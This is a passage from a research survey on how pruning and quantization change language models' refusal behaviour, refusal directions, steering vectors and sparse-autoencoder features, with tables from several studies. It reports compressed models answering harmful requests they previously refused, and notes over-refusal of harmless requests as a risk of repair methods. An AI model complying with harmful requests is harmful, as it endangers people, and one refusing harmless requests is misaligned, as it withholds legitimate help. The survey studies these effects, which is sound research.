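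AIRD did not restore the original refusal direction. When Chhabra and Khalili selected a direction again in each repaired model, it came from the same site as in the unrepaired pruned model and had a cosine of 0.991 to 0.997 with the direction selected there. In Llama-2 pruned with refusal text, the selected direction was 69 degrees from the original before the repair, and the repair can have moved it by only about 5 degrees. Safety improved even though the selected direction barely moved, so its low cosine with the original can't have been the main obstacle to refusal.

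The repair reduced compliance by enlarging the pruned models' output along the original direction, so that direction still influences refusal in them. This is evidence that a transferred vector can still steer a pruned model. However, the same edit might also make an unpruned model refuse more often, so the result isn't evidence that a change in direction caused the loss of safety. In Llama-2 pruned with refusal text, the repair reduced plain compliance to well below the original model's 16%, which looks more like a general push toward refusal than a return to the original behavior. Applying AIRD to the original model, and to pruned models with a random direction or their own refusal direction, would help to distinguish these explanations. Counting refusals of harmless requests after the repair would also help, because the five accuracy tests may not reveal an overcautious model.

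### Refusal rates after pruning and quantization

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reported the difference that Chhabra and Khalili set out to explain. It tested three 13-billion-parameter models, compressed with three pruning rules and two quantization methods, on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. Eight-bit quantization lowered scores by less than 3 points. At four bits, the Llama-2 chat model lost no more than 5 points on any aspect, and its ethics score rose from 54 to 76 under GPTQ. Pruning half the weights lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three aspects.

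These tests provide little evidence about refusal itself. Hong and colleagues recorded refusal only as a supplementary measure, and they counted any answer outside the expected set as a refusal, even if the model had misunderstood the question. They also pruned in the two-in-four pattern, which restricts the choice of weights more than the unstructured pruning used by Chhabra and Khalili. In one failure that does concern refusal, the three-bit GPTQ version of Llama-2 answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, while the less compressed versions answered 10% to 60%, and its toxicity score dropped by about 50 points. It also followed instructions poorly in general, and Hong and colleagues suspect that it was ignoring the system prompt, which told it to avoid toxic content. A model could fail in this way even if its refusal direction were intact.

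*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares pruning, quantization and distillation in newer models. Its overall safety score combines results on plain misuse requests, adversarial requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Quantization does not consistently preserve this score better than pruning. Llama-3.1-8B's score was 101% of its original value after Wanda removed half the weights, but only 84% after 4-bit GPTQ. Qwen2.5-7B's score was 77% of its original value after Wanda and 87% after GPTQ. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to the plain misuse and adversarial requests.

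| Compression | Llama-3.1, misuse | Llama-3.1, adversarial | Qwen2.5, misuse | Qwen2.5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 87 | 91 | 87 |
| Wanda, 50% | 78 | 91 | 86 | 35 |
| Wanda, two in four | 60 | 91 | 84 | 82 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 80 | 87 | 82 | 35 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 87 | 78 | 89 | 78 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 89 | 37 | 88 | 60 |

On plain misuse requests, the results agree with the earlier studies. The pruned models lost 5 to 27 points, and the quantized ones lost at most about 3. The adversarial scores show no such pattern, but they are less reliable. When humans checked a sample, the automatic judge's ratings matched theirs on all 13 misuse responses but on only 8 of 13 adversarial ones. Several values also recur to two decimal places in different tests and models, so some of the published scores may contain copying errors.

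Across 17 compressed models, Von Rad and colleagues found no relation between the share of general performance a model kept and the share of its safety score it kept (rank correlation −0.04). Perplexity and task accuracy are therefore poor predictors of whether a compressed model still refuses.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 versions of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In ten versions, text quality stayed the same or improved while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 11 percentage points. Seven of the ten used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows the changes for these seven in percentage points. BERTScore measures how similar a model's text is to a reference answer.

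| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

Kadadekar also extracted the refusal direction from all the AWQ and GPTQ models. Its cosine with the original direction was above 0.97 in every model, including those that had lost most of their refusals, and did not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. By contrast, Llama-2 pruned with refusal text had a very low cosine but an almost normal refusal rate. These results suggest that the cosine is of little use for predicting whether a compressed model refuses.

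A model can stop refusing while its refusal direction stays the same, because shifting the activations for harmful and harmless requests equally doesn't rotate the direction. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's score along the direction exceeds 5, and harmful requests score 6 on average. If compression lowers every score by 1.5, the model complies with most harmful requests. The model might also stop refusing because later layers respond less strongly to the same score. Kadadekar suggests measuring the magnitude of the refusal direction as a next step, and the average scores of harmful requests would be just as informative.

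Another possible explanation is that the test setup, rather than quantization, caused much of the drop. Rounding weights to four bits should not make a model's answers 8 points more similar to the reference. Kadadekar combined earlier evaluations of models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, with new AWQ and GPTQ runs in different software. Refusal rates, as scored by a judge model, changed by less than 3 points for four-bit GGUF models, compared with up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. A difference in how the software formatted prompts could both raise the quality scores and lower the refusal rates. In that case, the high cosines would show only that quantization preserved the direction, which is consistent with the idea that preserving it preserves refusal.

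Refusals also change in wording, which makes them harder to count. In the models that lost the most refusals, the remaining ones were longer and began in more varied ways. Matching standard phrases can miss such replies, and the largest changes the judge found for AWQ and GPTQ were indeed smaller than the largest in the table. They were still large, and all ten versions stayed in the dangerous group when a second judge model relabeled 11,470 responses. Kadadekar built a warning score from changes in the length and opening words of refusals, and it flagged all ten. He chose its weights and cutoffs on the same 45 compressed versions, so it may do worse on new ones.

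Model size may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Kadadekar observed the largest losses in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, while Mistral-7B lost only 12 to 16 points at four bits. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that von Rad and colleagues quantized to four bits lost almost none of their refusals of plain misuse requests.

### Protecting refusal during pruning

In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve refusal during pruning instead of repairing it afterwards. Their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), builds on an existing method called Probe Pruning, which selects the parts of the model to skip separately for each batch of prompts. AAPP therefore does not produce one smaller model. The "probe" is a small trial run on a few important tokens, not a classifier that reads concepts from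 activations.

The method prunes channels, the individual inputs of a weight matrix. It scores each channel by combining the size of its weights with the strength of its activations, much as Wanda scores single weights. It calculates activation strength by blending the activations from the trial run with stored averages from ordinary text. For a layer with C channels and a pruning ratio of r, it keeps the (1 − r)C channels with the highest scores and skips the rest.

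AAPP adds a check for harmful prompts. Patel and colleagues stored the typical channel activity for a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones. They scale each activity pattern so that it sums to 1 and compare the new pattern p with each stored pattern q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The sum runs over the channels c, and a smaller value means a closer match. Suppose a layer has three channels and the trial run gives activities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The stored harmful pattern is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the benign one is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.05 from the harmful pattern and 0.27 from the benign one, so AAPP should treat the prompt as harmful. The paper's explanation is consistent with this, but its printed formula swaps the two terms and would trigger the check for benign prompts.

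When the check detects a harmful prompt, AAPP first keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total. It then selects the other channels to keep by score, as usual. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, the pruned Llama-2-7B refused 57% of the test prompts under AAPP, 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The 50% improvement in the abstract is the relative difference between 57% and 38%. The gain over Probe Pruning was smaller in the other two models, at 37% and 13%.

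More refusals are an improvement only if the extra refused prompts are harmful, so Patel and colleagues also compared the pruned models' decisions with those of the unpruned model. In Llama-2, AAPP raised agreement from 62% to 74% and reduced the rate of wrongly accepted prompts from 31% to 25%. In Qwen2.5-14B, agreement rose from 82% to 86% and the rate of wrongly accepted prompts fell from 17% to 9%. These figures come from the paper's table, and its text gives somewhat different ones for Llama-2.

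These results suggest that one can protect refusal without knowing its direction. AAPP keeps channels that are active on harmful prompts, even if they are just as active on harmless ones, so some of them probably have no special connection with refusal. Choosing channels by how much their activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, or by how much they write along the refusal direction, might protect refusal with fewer channels. Patel and colleagues did not test these alternatives or measure the refusal direction.

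The refusal direction would be difficult to measure in a model pruned with AAPP, because AAPP can keep different channels for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference of means would then include the effect of the pruning decision. A probe trained on these activations could appear to detect harmful requests when it is partly detecting which channels AAPP kept.

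## Steering compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili found that a refusal vector extracted from a pruned or quantized model can still change the model's behavior, but they did not measure whether compression worsens the drawbacks of steering. Two later studies of quantized models help fill this gap. Bhandari and Wade refitted a steering vector at each precision and compared the drawbacks. Makarov applied both transferred and refitted steering to the same 4-bit models.

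### Comparing models at the same behavioral effect

Bhandari and Wade steered the length of reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They also steered the sentiment of text from the first three, but left out Gemma because it needed a range of strengths about ten times as wide. For each model they compared 16-bit weights with INT8 and NF4. At each precision they used the same contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector, as a difference of means at a layer halfway through the model, and added it at the last token position throughout generation. They repeated this with five new sets of prompts.

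To compare costs fairly, they first chose a target effect that every version of the model had to reach. If E(α) is the measured effect at strength α, and E_max is its most extreme value in the full-precision model, the target is

E* = E(0) + f (E_max − E(0))

They used f = 0.5 unless steering that far cost the full-precision model more than ten points on GSM8K, in which case they tried 0.4 and then 0.3. For each version, α* is the strength at which its own curve reaches E*. The cost is the accuracy lost on GSM8K between α = 0 and α*, and the result of interest is

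contrast = cost in the quantized model − cost in the full-precision model

For example, suppose steering can raise the share of positive replies in a full-precision model from 20% to 80%. With f = 0.5, the target is 50%.

| | Full precision | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive replies at α = 4 | 50% | 45% |
| Positive replies at α = 5 | 58% | 55% |
| Strength needed for 50% | 4 | 4.5 |
| Math accuracy, unsteered | 90% | 86% |
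| Math accuracy at α = 4 | 87% | 84% |
| Math accuracy at α = 5 | 85% | 82% |
| Math accuracy at 50% positive replies | 87% | 83% |
| Cost of steering | 3 points | 3 points |

The difference between the two models is zero. If we compared them at α = 4, steering would seem to do less damage in the 4-bit copy, with a loss of 2 points, but only because it had less effect there.

The measured effect of steering on ability also depends on the test. Bhandari and Wade had planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but accuracy on it stayed flat at every steering strength. The model answers each MMLU question in a single step, so a vector added at the last token acts only once. When Bhandari and Wade added the vector at every token of the prompt, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. GSM8K requires a written solution, so the vector acts on each new token.

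### Sentiment steering under INT8 and NF4

The refitted vectors reached the target effect in the quantized models at 0.74 to 1.12 times the strength needed at full precision. Steering to that effect lowered the full-precision models' GSM8K scores by 2 to 5 points. The table shows the contrasts in percentage points, with 90% intervals. A positive number means that steering lowered performance more after quantization.

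| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three pooled | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade decided to treat two losses as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely between −3 and +3 points. The pooled INT8 result meets this criterion. The pooled NF4 result and all single-model results are inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade describe the INT8 result as provisional because they had data for only three of the twelve planned combinations of model and behavior.

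The verdict also depends on how the interval is calculated. The published pooled interval matches a calculation that gives Qwen about 60% of the weight and uses the normal distribution. The intervals for individual models use the wider t distribution, which allows for the small number of runs. Using the t distribution for the pool of three models would give an interval of about −3.9 to +2.0, which no longer fits inside the margin. The upper end matters most to someone who wants to steer an INT8 model, and even the wider interval limits the added penalty to about 2 points.

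The pooled NF4 figure hides a difference between Mistral and the other two models. Before any steering, Mistral lost 18 points of accuracy under NF4, several times the loss from steering. It lost 6.5 points under INT8, and a second set of runs gave similar results. The other models lost at most 5 points under NF4. Bhandari and Wade suggest that steering reduced Mistral's accuracy less under NF4 partly because the model had less accuracy left to lose.

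Having less accuracy to lose can't be the whole explanation, because it can shrink the loss from steering to zero but can't turn it into a gain. If steering lowered accuracy by at most 5 points at full precision, a contrast of −8 means it raised the NF4 model's accuracy by at least about 3 points. That gain could come from chance or from a helpful side effect, such as more complete answers. In the other two models, NF4 seems to add a little over a point to the loss, but the intervals are too wide to rule out an increase of several points or none.

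The vectors changed little, even under NF4. The NF4 vectors' cosine similarity to the full-precision ones was lowest for Llama, at 0.945 to 0.962, and highest for Gemma, at 0.988 to 0.990. Length steering also did the most harm and was least stable in Llama, and Bhandari and Wade propose that quantization disturbs directions most where steering is already fragile. Four models are too few to establish this. In the sentiment test, NF4 increased the estimated harm from steering about as much in Llama as in Qwen, although Llama's vector had rotated further.

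### Collapse at high strength

Steering the length of reasoning worked only within a limited range. Bhandari and Wade counted a reply as failed if it reached 2,048 tokens without ending or fell into repetition, and measured the median length of the rest. In Qwen, increasing the steering strength α from 0 to 40 raised the median smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens. At higher strengths, replies grew toward the limit and then no longer ended before reaching it. Steering in the other direction made replies somewhat shorter, then suddenly empty.

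The table shows the range of steering strengths, α, at which there were almost no failures. The vectors have length 1, so α is also the length of the added vector. The fourth column compares this length with the typical length of the residual stream.

| Model | Residual stream length | Safe range of α | Largest safe α relative to the stream | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
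| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 15% | about 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 85% | about 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 38% | about 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 50% | about 12% |

The largest safe strength varies 50-fold between models, but less than sixfold when measured relative to the residual stream. A strength tuned on one model is therefore a poor guide to another. Quantization left the shape of the curves and the collapse points largely unchanged, but with only about ten prompts at each strength, a small shift in the collapse point would have been hard to detect.

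The collapse also broke the matched-effect method. If replies normally have 200 tokens and steering can lengthen them to 260, the method should treat 260 as the most extreme value. But when every reply fails, the recorded length is 0, which is further from 200, so the method uses 0 instead. The halfway point is then 100 tokens, which steering toward longer replies reaches only as the replies collapse. Where at least 30% of replies failed near the chosen strength, the measured loss averaged 53 points, compared with 8 where fewer than 5% failed.

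Bhandari and Wade corrected the method by ignoring steering strengths with failure rates above 10%, which changes the target in the example to 230 tokens. Under this rule, lengthening responses lowered the full-precision models' math accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Llama lost 2.1 points at full precision and 23.1 under INT8, but the INT8 runs had a standard deviation of about 33 points. Bhandari and Wade had also used the old rule to choose where to measure accuracy, so some of the new losses are interpolated between distant measurements. The length results therefore can't show whether quantization increases the accuracy loss from steering.

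### Transferred steering under NF4

Bhandari and Wade always used a vector from the model they were steering. Makarov tested transfer by steering Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B away from toxic text. Each model continued 3,000 toxic prompts for up to 50 tokens, and a classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

The plain method adds the difference of means to every token. Makarov also tested clustered maps, which can push different tokens in different directions. The main one sorts the activations of tokens from toxic comments into 32 groups, does the same for non-toxic comments, and pairs each toxic group with similar non-toxic ones. It then moves each token mostly in the direction from the nearest toxic groups to their non-toxic partners. With one group on each side, the map is the same as the plain difference of means.

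At full precision and strength 3, the plain difference of means lowered average toxicity from 0.167 to 0.025 in Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 in Granite. The clustered map lowered it further, both at full precision and after quantization. The table shows how much less toxicity remained with the clustered map than with the plain method under the same conditions.

| Condition | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|
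| Full precision | 39% | 61% |
| INT8, transferred | 29% | 60% |
| NF4, transferred | 46% | 56% |
| NF4, refitted | 36% | 57% |

The clustered map removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity that each quantized model produced without steering. Together with the table, this implies that the plain difference of means removed roughly 70% to 89%. Quantization also changed toxicity without steering, as it had changed Mistral's math accuracy. NF4 raised it by 12% in Granite and 8% in Gemma, although the increase in Gemma was not significant after correction for multiple tests. INT8 had no significant effect.

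Makarov compared transfer with refitting under NF4 for the plain difference of means and three clustered maps, at three strengths in both models. For the plain method and two of the maps, transfer never changed toxicity significantly. The 95% intervals limit any increase to 14% of the toxicity that remains when the plain method is used at full precision. At strength 3, this limit is 0.0035 in Gemma and 0.007 in Granite, or 2% to 3% of the toxicity of unsteered text. At strength 1, where the plain method leaves much more toxicity, the limit is about 8% of the unsteered level.

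The transferred version of the third map left significantly less toxicity than the refitted version in four of six comparisons. This map gives small groups as much weight as large ones, which makes its average push unstable. Restarting the grouping from a different random seed changed the push by 12% to 29% at full precision, about as much as NF4 did. Refitting can therefore replace a good map with a worse one by chance, and Makarov refitted each map only once.

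Transfer had few clear side effects. Four of the 24 comparisons of how repetitive the text was showed a significant difference. Three of these favored transfer, all for the unstable map, and one favored refitting.

### Non-significance and equivalence

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equivalent. Suppose a transferred vector leaves 10% more toxicity than a refitted one, with a 95% interval from −10% to +30%. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but a 30% increase is also consistent with the data. To show equivalence, an experimenter chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, and the whole interval must lie within that limit in both directions.

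Makarov describes the transfer result as an absence of evidence for a difference, not as an equivalence test. Readers can still use the 14% bound to judge whether such an increase would matter to them. The bound is looser for the clustered map, which leaves less toxicity than the plain method. In Granite at strength 3, the map leaves 39% as much, so an increase equal to 14% of the toxicity remaining under the plain method would be 36% of that remaining under the map.

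The test was also easy for the plain difference of means. In these two models, the NF4 vectors had cosines of at least 0.993 with the originals, so the transferred and refitted vectors were nearly the same. In Bhandari and Wade's Llama, the cosine fell as low as 0.945, and the part of a transferred vector perpendicular to the refitted one would be about three times as large. The larger models in that study would therefore be a harder test of transfer.

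The two studies show that refitted vectors still steer under INT8 and NF4, and that transferred vectors work about as well as refitted ones for toxicity in two small models under NF4. Makarov also transferred maps to INT8 but did not refit them there. Neither study tested GPTQ, AWQ or fewer than four bits. The omission of GPTQ and AWQ is important because both methods rely on calibration text, which may not contain the concept.

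The side effects of transferred steering are also unknown. Makarov ran the plain method at extra strengths to compare maps at matched toxicity at full precision, but did not repeat those runs on the quantized models. Low toxicity and similar repetition don't rule out a loss of other abilities, such as the math skills that Bhandari and Wade measured. All the steered texts were short, and the toxicity classifier was trained on comments from the same collection as the steering data.

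### Steering pruned models to finish their answers

In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) steered pruned reasoning models, which write out long solutions before giving an answer. They found that pruning often prevents these models from finishing. On math problems that an unpruned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved, raising the pruned version's sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the share of unfinished solutions from 3.8% to 16.8%, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished solutions already contained the correct answer.

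The model pruned to 60% sparsity could still predict where to stop reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it the unpruned model's solutions to competition problems, it assigned a 96% probability to the end-of-reasoning marker where the unpruned model had stopped. At 70% sparsity, the probability was only 4%. When writing their own solutions, the pruned models tended to repeat earlier paragraphs and get stuck in loops.

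The direction for finishing was found by cutting off the unpruned model's correct solutions at a point where the answer had already appeared. A pruned model then continued each truncated solution many times. Some continuations finished, and others ran to the 16,384-token limit. The direction is the difference between the mean activations of these two groups. Since both groups continue the same text, the content of the problem largely cancels in the subtraction.

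For each model, they extracted one direction from a version with 50% or 60% sparsity and used it at all the other sparsity levels. The table shows averages over two math benchmarks and one coding benchmark, before and after steering.

| Model and sparsity | Source of the direction | Solutions finished (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, 10% | 50% sparse version | 61.4 → 65.5 | 52.4 → 54.9 |
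| OpenThinker3-1.5B, 50% | Same version | 40.8 → 49.3 | 29.2 → 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B, 50% | 60% sparse version | 76.8 → 80.5 | 43.3 → 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B, 60% | Same version | 35.4 → 48.1 | 14.7 → 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, 50% | 60% sparse version | 78.2 → 81.1 | 60.2 → 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, 60% | Same version | 55.3 → 62.3 | 44.0 → 47.1 |

Many gains on single benchmarks are within the variation between runs, but the share of finished solutions rose in 16 of 18 cases and never fell. The gains look larger when the direction came from the version being steered, mainly because those versions had more unfinished solutions. As a share of the unfinished solutions, the gain was 11% to 16% with a direction from a version at another sparsity and 14% to 20% with one from that same version. The direction also worked across pruning methods. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model pruned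 to 50% with Wanda, a direction from a SparseGPT version raised the share of finished competition problems from 47.5% to 64.2%.

Directions computed at different sparsities had cosine similarities of 0.78 to 0.98. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cosine was 0.98 between 40% and 50% sparsity and 0.88 between 40% and 60%, so the direction rotated further as pruning increased. Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled the labels marking continuations as finished or unfinished. The resulting directions had average cosines of 0.32 to 0.43, far above the 0.02 expected from random vectors, so even meaningless directions can be similar in related models. The real cosines were higher than the shuffled ones in all 15 comparisons. None of these comparisons included the unpruned models, which rarely left a continuation unfinished.

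SEAL, an older method that Nguyen and colleagues used for comparison, is a better test of transfer from an unpruned model. Its vector steers models away from rechecking their work and toward taking the next step, and in the main comparison it seems to come from the unpruned model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at 60% sparsity, SEAL raised the share of finished solutions from 55.3% to 63.9% and accuracy from 44.0% to 46.0%. It lowered accuracy in some other models, such as the Llama model at 50% sparsity, where the average fell from 43.3% to 42.5%. So a vector from an unpruned model can still steer a pruned one, though this doesn't always improve accuracy.

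The method has no clear counterpart for a concept such as honesty, because the loops are largely a symptom of pruning and the direction corrects damage that is rare in the original model. Nguyen and colleagues also chose α separately for each sparsity to maximize accuracy on other problems, so we can't tell from their results whether the same change in behavior takes stronger steering after pruning. In their formula, α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation, and they used values from 0.5 to 2. In Bhandari and Wade's length test, Qwen2.5-7B began to fail when the vector was about 22% as long as a typical activation. The models and layers differ, but such strong steering could well have side effects beyond math and code.

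### Adding back what pruning removed

Other researchers have added vectors to pruned models to repair them, without aiming at any particular concept. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, introduced RestoreLCC, which works on attention heads. A head is one of several parts of an attention layer that run in parallel, and each produces its own short vector. RestoreLCC runs the same text through the original and pruned models and records what each head has lost:

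lost activation = output in the original model − output in the pruned model

It then splits these losses into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, using singular value decomposition. Training on a set of instructions and answers determines how much of each direction to add back:

repaired output = pruned output + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + b

The numbers β and the extra vector b are the same for every input, so the repair adds one constant vector to each chosen head. The method repairs the 10% to 25% of heads where a probe using the repaired activations can best tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

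Feng and colleagues tested RestoreLCC on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after Wanda had removed half the weights. Pruning had lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.1%. RestoreLCC raised it to 58.8%, recovering about 80% of the loss, while LoRA training raised it to 56.3%. A few constant vectors can therefore have a large effect on a pruned model.

This is weaker evidence that pruning leaves the old directions usable. If a head's output has 128 dimensions, the 128 perpendicular directions cover all of them, so the β terms can sum to any constant vector, but b alone can also produce any constant vector. Removing the β terms still lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.1%. Since the lost directions did not make any new vector possible, they must have helped training find a better one. Training can also add skills that the original model lacked. After training on 100 BoolQ examples,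 a model with 60% sparsity scored 75.3% on that task, slightly more than the original's 75.0%.

A repair that adds a constant vector to the activations can't undo the rotation of a concept direction at the point where it is added, because it shifts both class averages equally. It could correct the threshold of a transferred probe there, and nonlinear steps in later layers could turn the shift into a change in the concept's direction. Feng and colleagues measured perplexity and task accuracy, so their results don't show whether the repair brings concept directions in later layers closer to the originals.

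## Features found by sparse autoencoders, before and after compression

The earlier experiments tested concepts that researchers had chosen in advance, such as truth and refusal. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions without labels, so comparing them before and after compression tests survival across much more of what a model represents.

### A learned dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy activations through a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It computes

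z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is an activation, z lists how active each feature is, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The second term penalizes total feature activity, although some versions instead keep only the k most active features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, for a total activity of 7. It also equals 5 times the third, for a total activity of 5. The penalty favors the single feature, so common combinations tend to get their own features.

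The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. A public autoencoder for this model has 16,384 features, fewer than a hundred of which are active on a typical token. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it. A concept such as honesty may have no single feature.

Each row of W_enc works like a probe, and each column of W_dec can serve as a steering vector. Using the original autoencoder on a compressed model therefore tests thousands of transferred directions at once, while training a new autoencoder on the compressed model refits them.

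### Overall reconstruction

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tests public autoencoders on copies of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B after pruning half the weights with Wanda. In the residual stream at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, the public autoencoder explained 86.7% of the variance in the activations, compared with 88.3% for one trained on the pruned model. The paper concludes that retraining may be unnecessary.

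However, the retrained autoencoder is a poor standard for comparison because it wasn't sparse. It had an average of 4,659 features active at once, compared with 82 for the transferred one, and 4,659 directions can reconstruct almost any vector in 2,304 dimensions. In GPT-2, removing up to 90% of the autoencoder's own weights only slightly worsened its reconstruction of the residual stream, so reconstruction may not be a sensitive test.

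Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also measured the unpruned models. The table gives the percentage of variance that the original autoencoders left unexplained.

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 30% | Wanda, 50% | Magnitude, 30% | Magnitude, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.7 | 28.3 | 37.3 | 36.9 | 53.3 |

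They conclude that existing autoencoders remain usable after Wanda pruning up to 50% sparsity. But at that sparsity, Gemma 3's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, roughly equivalent to picking the next token at random from 34,000 candidates, so the autoencoder was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that no longer worked. At 30% sparsity, the autoencoder left less variance unexplained after Wanda than after magnitude pruning, but Wanda gave a higher perplexity (822 compared with 333).

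A few very large dimensions may account for the low figures for Gemma 3. The official autoencoder explained 98.9% of the variance with only 11 active features. When Borobia and colleagues rescaled every dimension to the same variance and trained their own autoencoders, these explained 63% with 64 active features.

Scores based on the model's predictions can also look better than they should. A common score compares the rise in loss from inserting the reconstruction into the model with the rise from setting the whole layer to zero. For the retrained autoencoder in Gemma, the loss was 3.13 without the autoencoder, 3.30 with it and 12.44 with the layer at zero. This gives a score of (12.44 − 3.30) / (12.44 − 3.13) = 0.98, even though inserting the reconstruction raised perplexity by 19%.

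### Loss of individual features

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested whether individual features still work after pruning. They used the original autoencoders throughout and two measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests:

- Spurious correlation removal uses data in which, for example, profession and gender go together. It switches off the ten features most closely tied to gender and measures how much this helps a classifier recognize profession alone.
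- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the ten features most closely tied to one class. The probe for that class should get worse, while probes for other classes should not.

The table gives averages for layers 9 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Unpruned | Wanda | SparseGPT | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.876 | 0.851 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
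| Preserved predictions | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.964 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.305 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.130 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.009 |

After magnitude pruning, the prediction score was 98% of its original value, but the two feature scores fell to 43% and 21% of theirs. After pruning with Wanda, the feature scores were at 79% and 72%. Some of the loss under magnitude pruning may have occurred because pruning broke the model, since Borobia and colleagues measured a perplexity above 300,000 for Gemma-2-2B at the same sparsity. The larger Gemma-2-9B lost less. Averaged over its layers, its feature scores were 71% and 49% of their original values after magnitude pruning, and 90% and 68% after Wanda.

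Gupte, Zhang and Khalili attribute the damage to perturbation energy, the average squared length of the error that pruning adds to a layer's output. Weight errors add the most energy along the directions in which the layer's inputs are largest, so a pruning rule has to take those directions into account. Magnitude pruning doesn't, and it produced about twice as much perturbation energy as Wanda or SparseGPT. But SparseGPT had slightly less energy than Wanda and still scored worse in every row of the table, so energy can't fully explain the damage. The theory gives an upper limit on the reconstruction error but doesn't predict which features will be damaged.

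The middle layers had the least perturbation energy of their own but the most damage on average, probably because errors carry over from earlier layers. Pruning the early layers less and the later ones more, at the same average sparsity, reduced perplexity under Wanda from 212 to 148. This agrees with the truth-probe experiments, in which sparing the first ten layers helped a probe at layer 12. The effect of this pruning schedule on the features is unknown.

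Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same 500,000 tokens through the original and quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B and correlated each feature's activity in the two. He counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 7 | 81% | 0.94 |
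| 6 | 51% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.49 |

The quantization was plain rounding with one step size per row, which is cruder than the usual 4-bit methods. The four-bit weights had an error of about 20%, and the five-bit weights about 9%. NF4 also has an error of about 9% on Gaussian weights, so the five-bit results may be the better guide to NF4.

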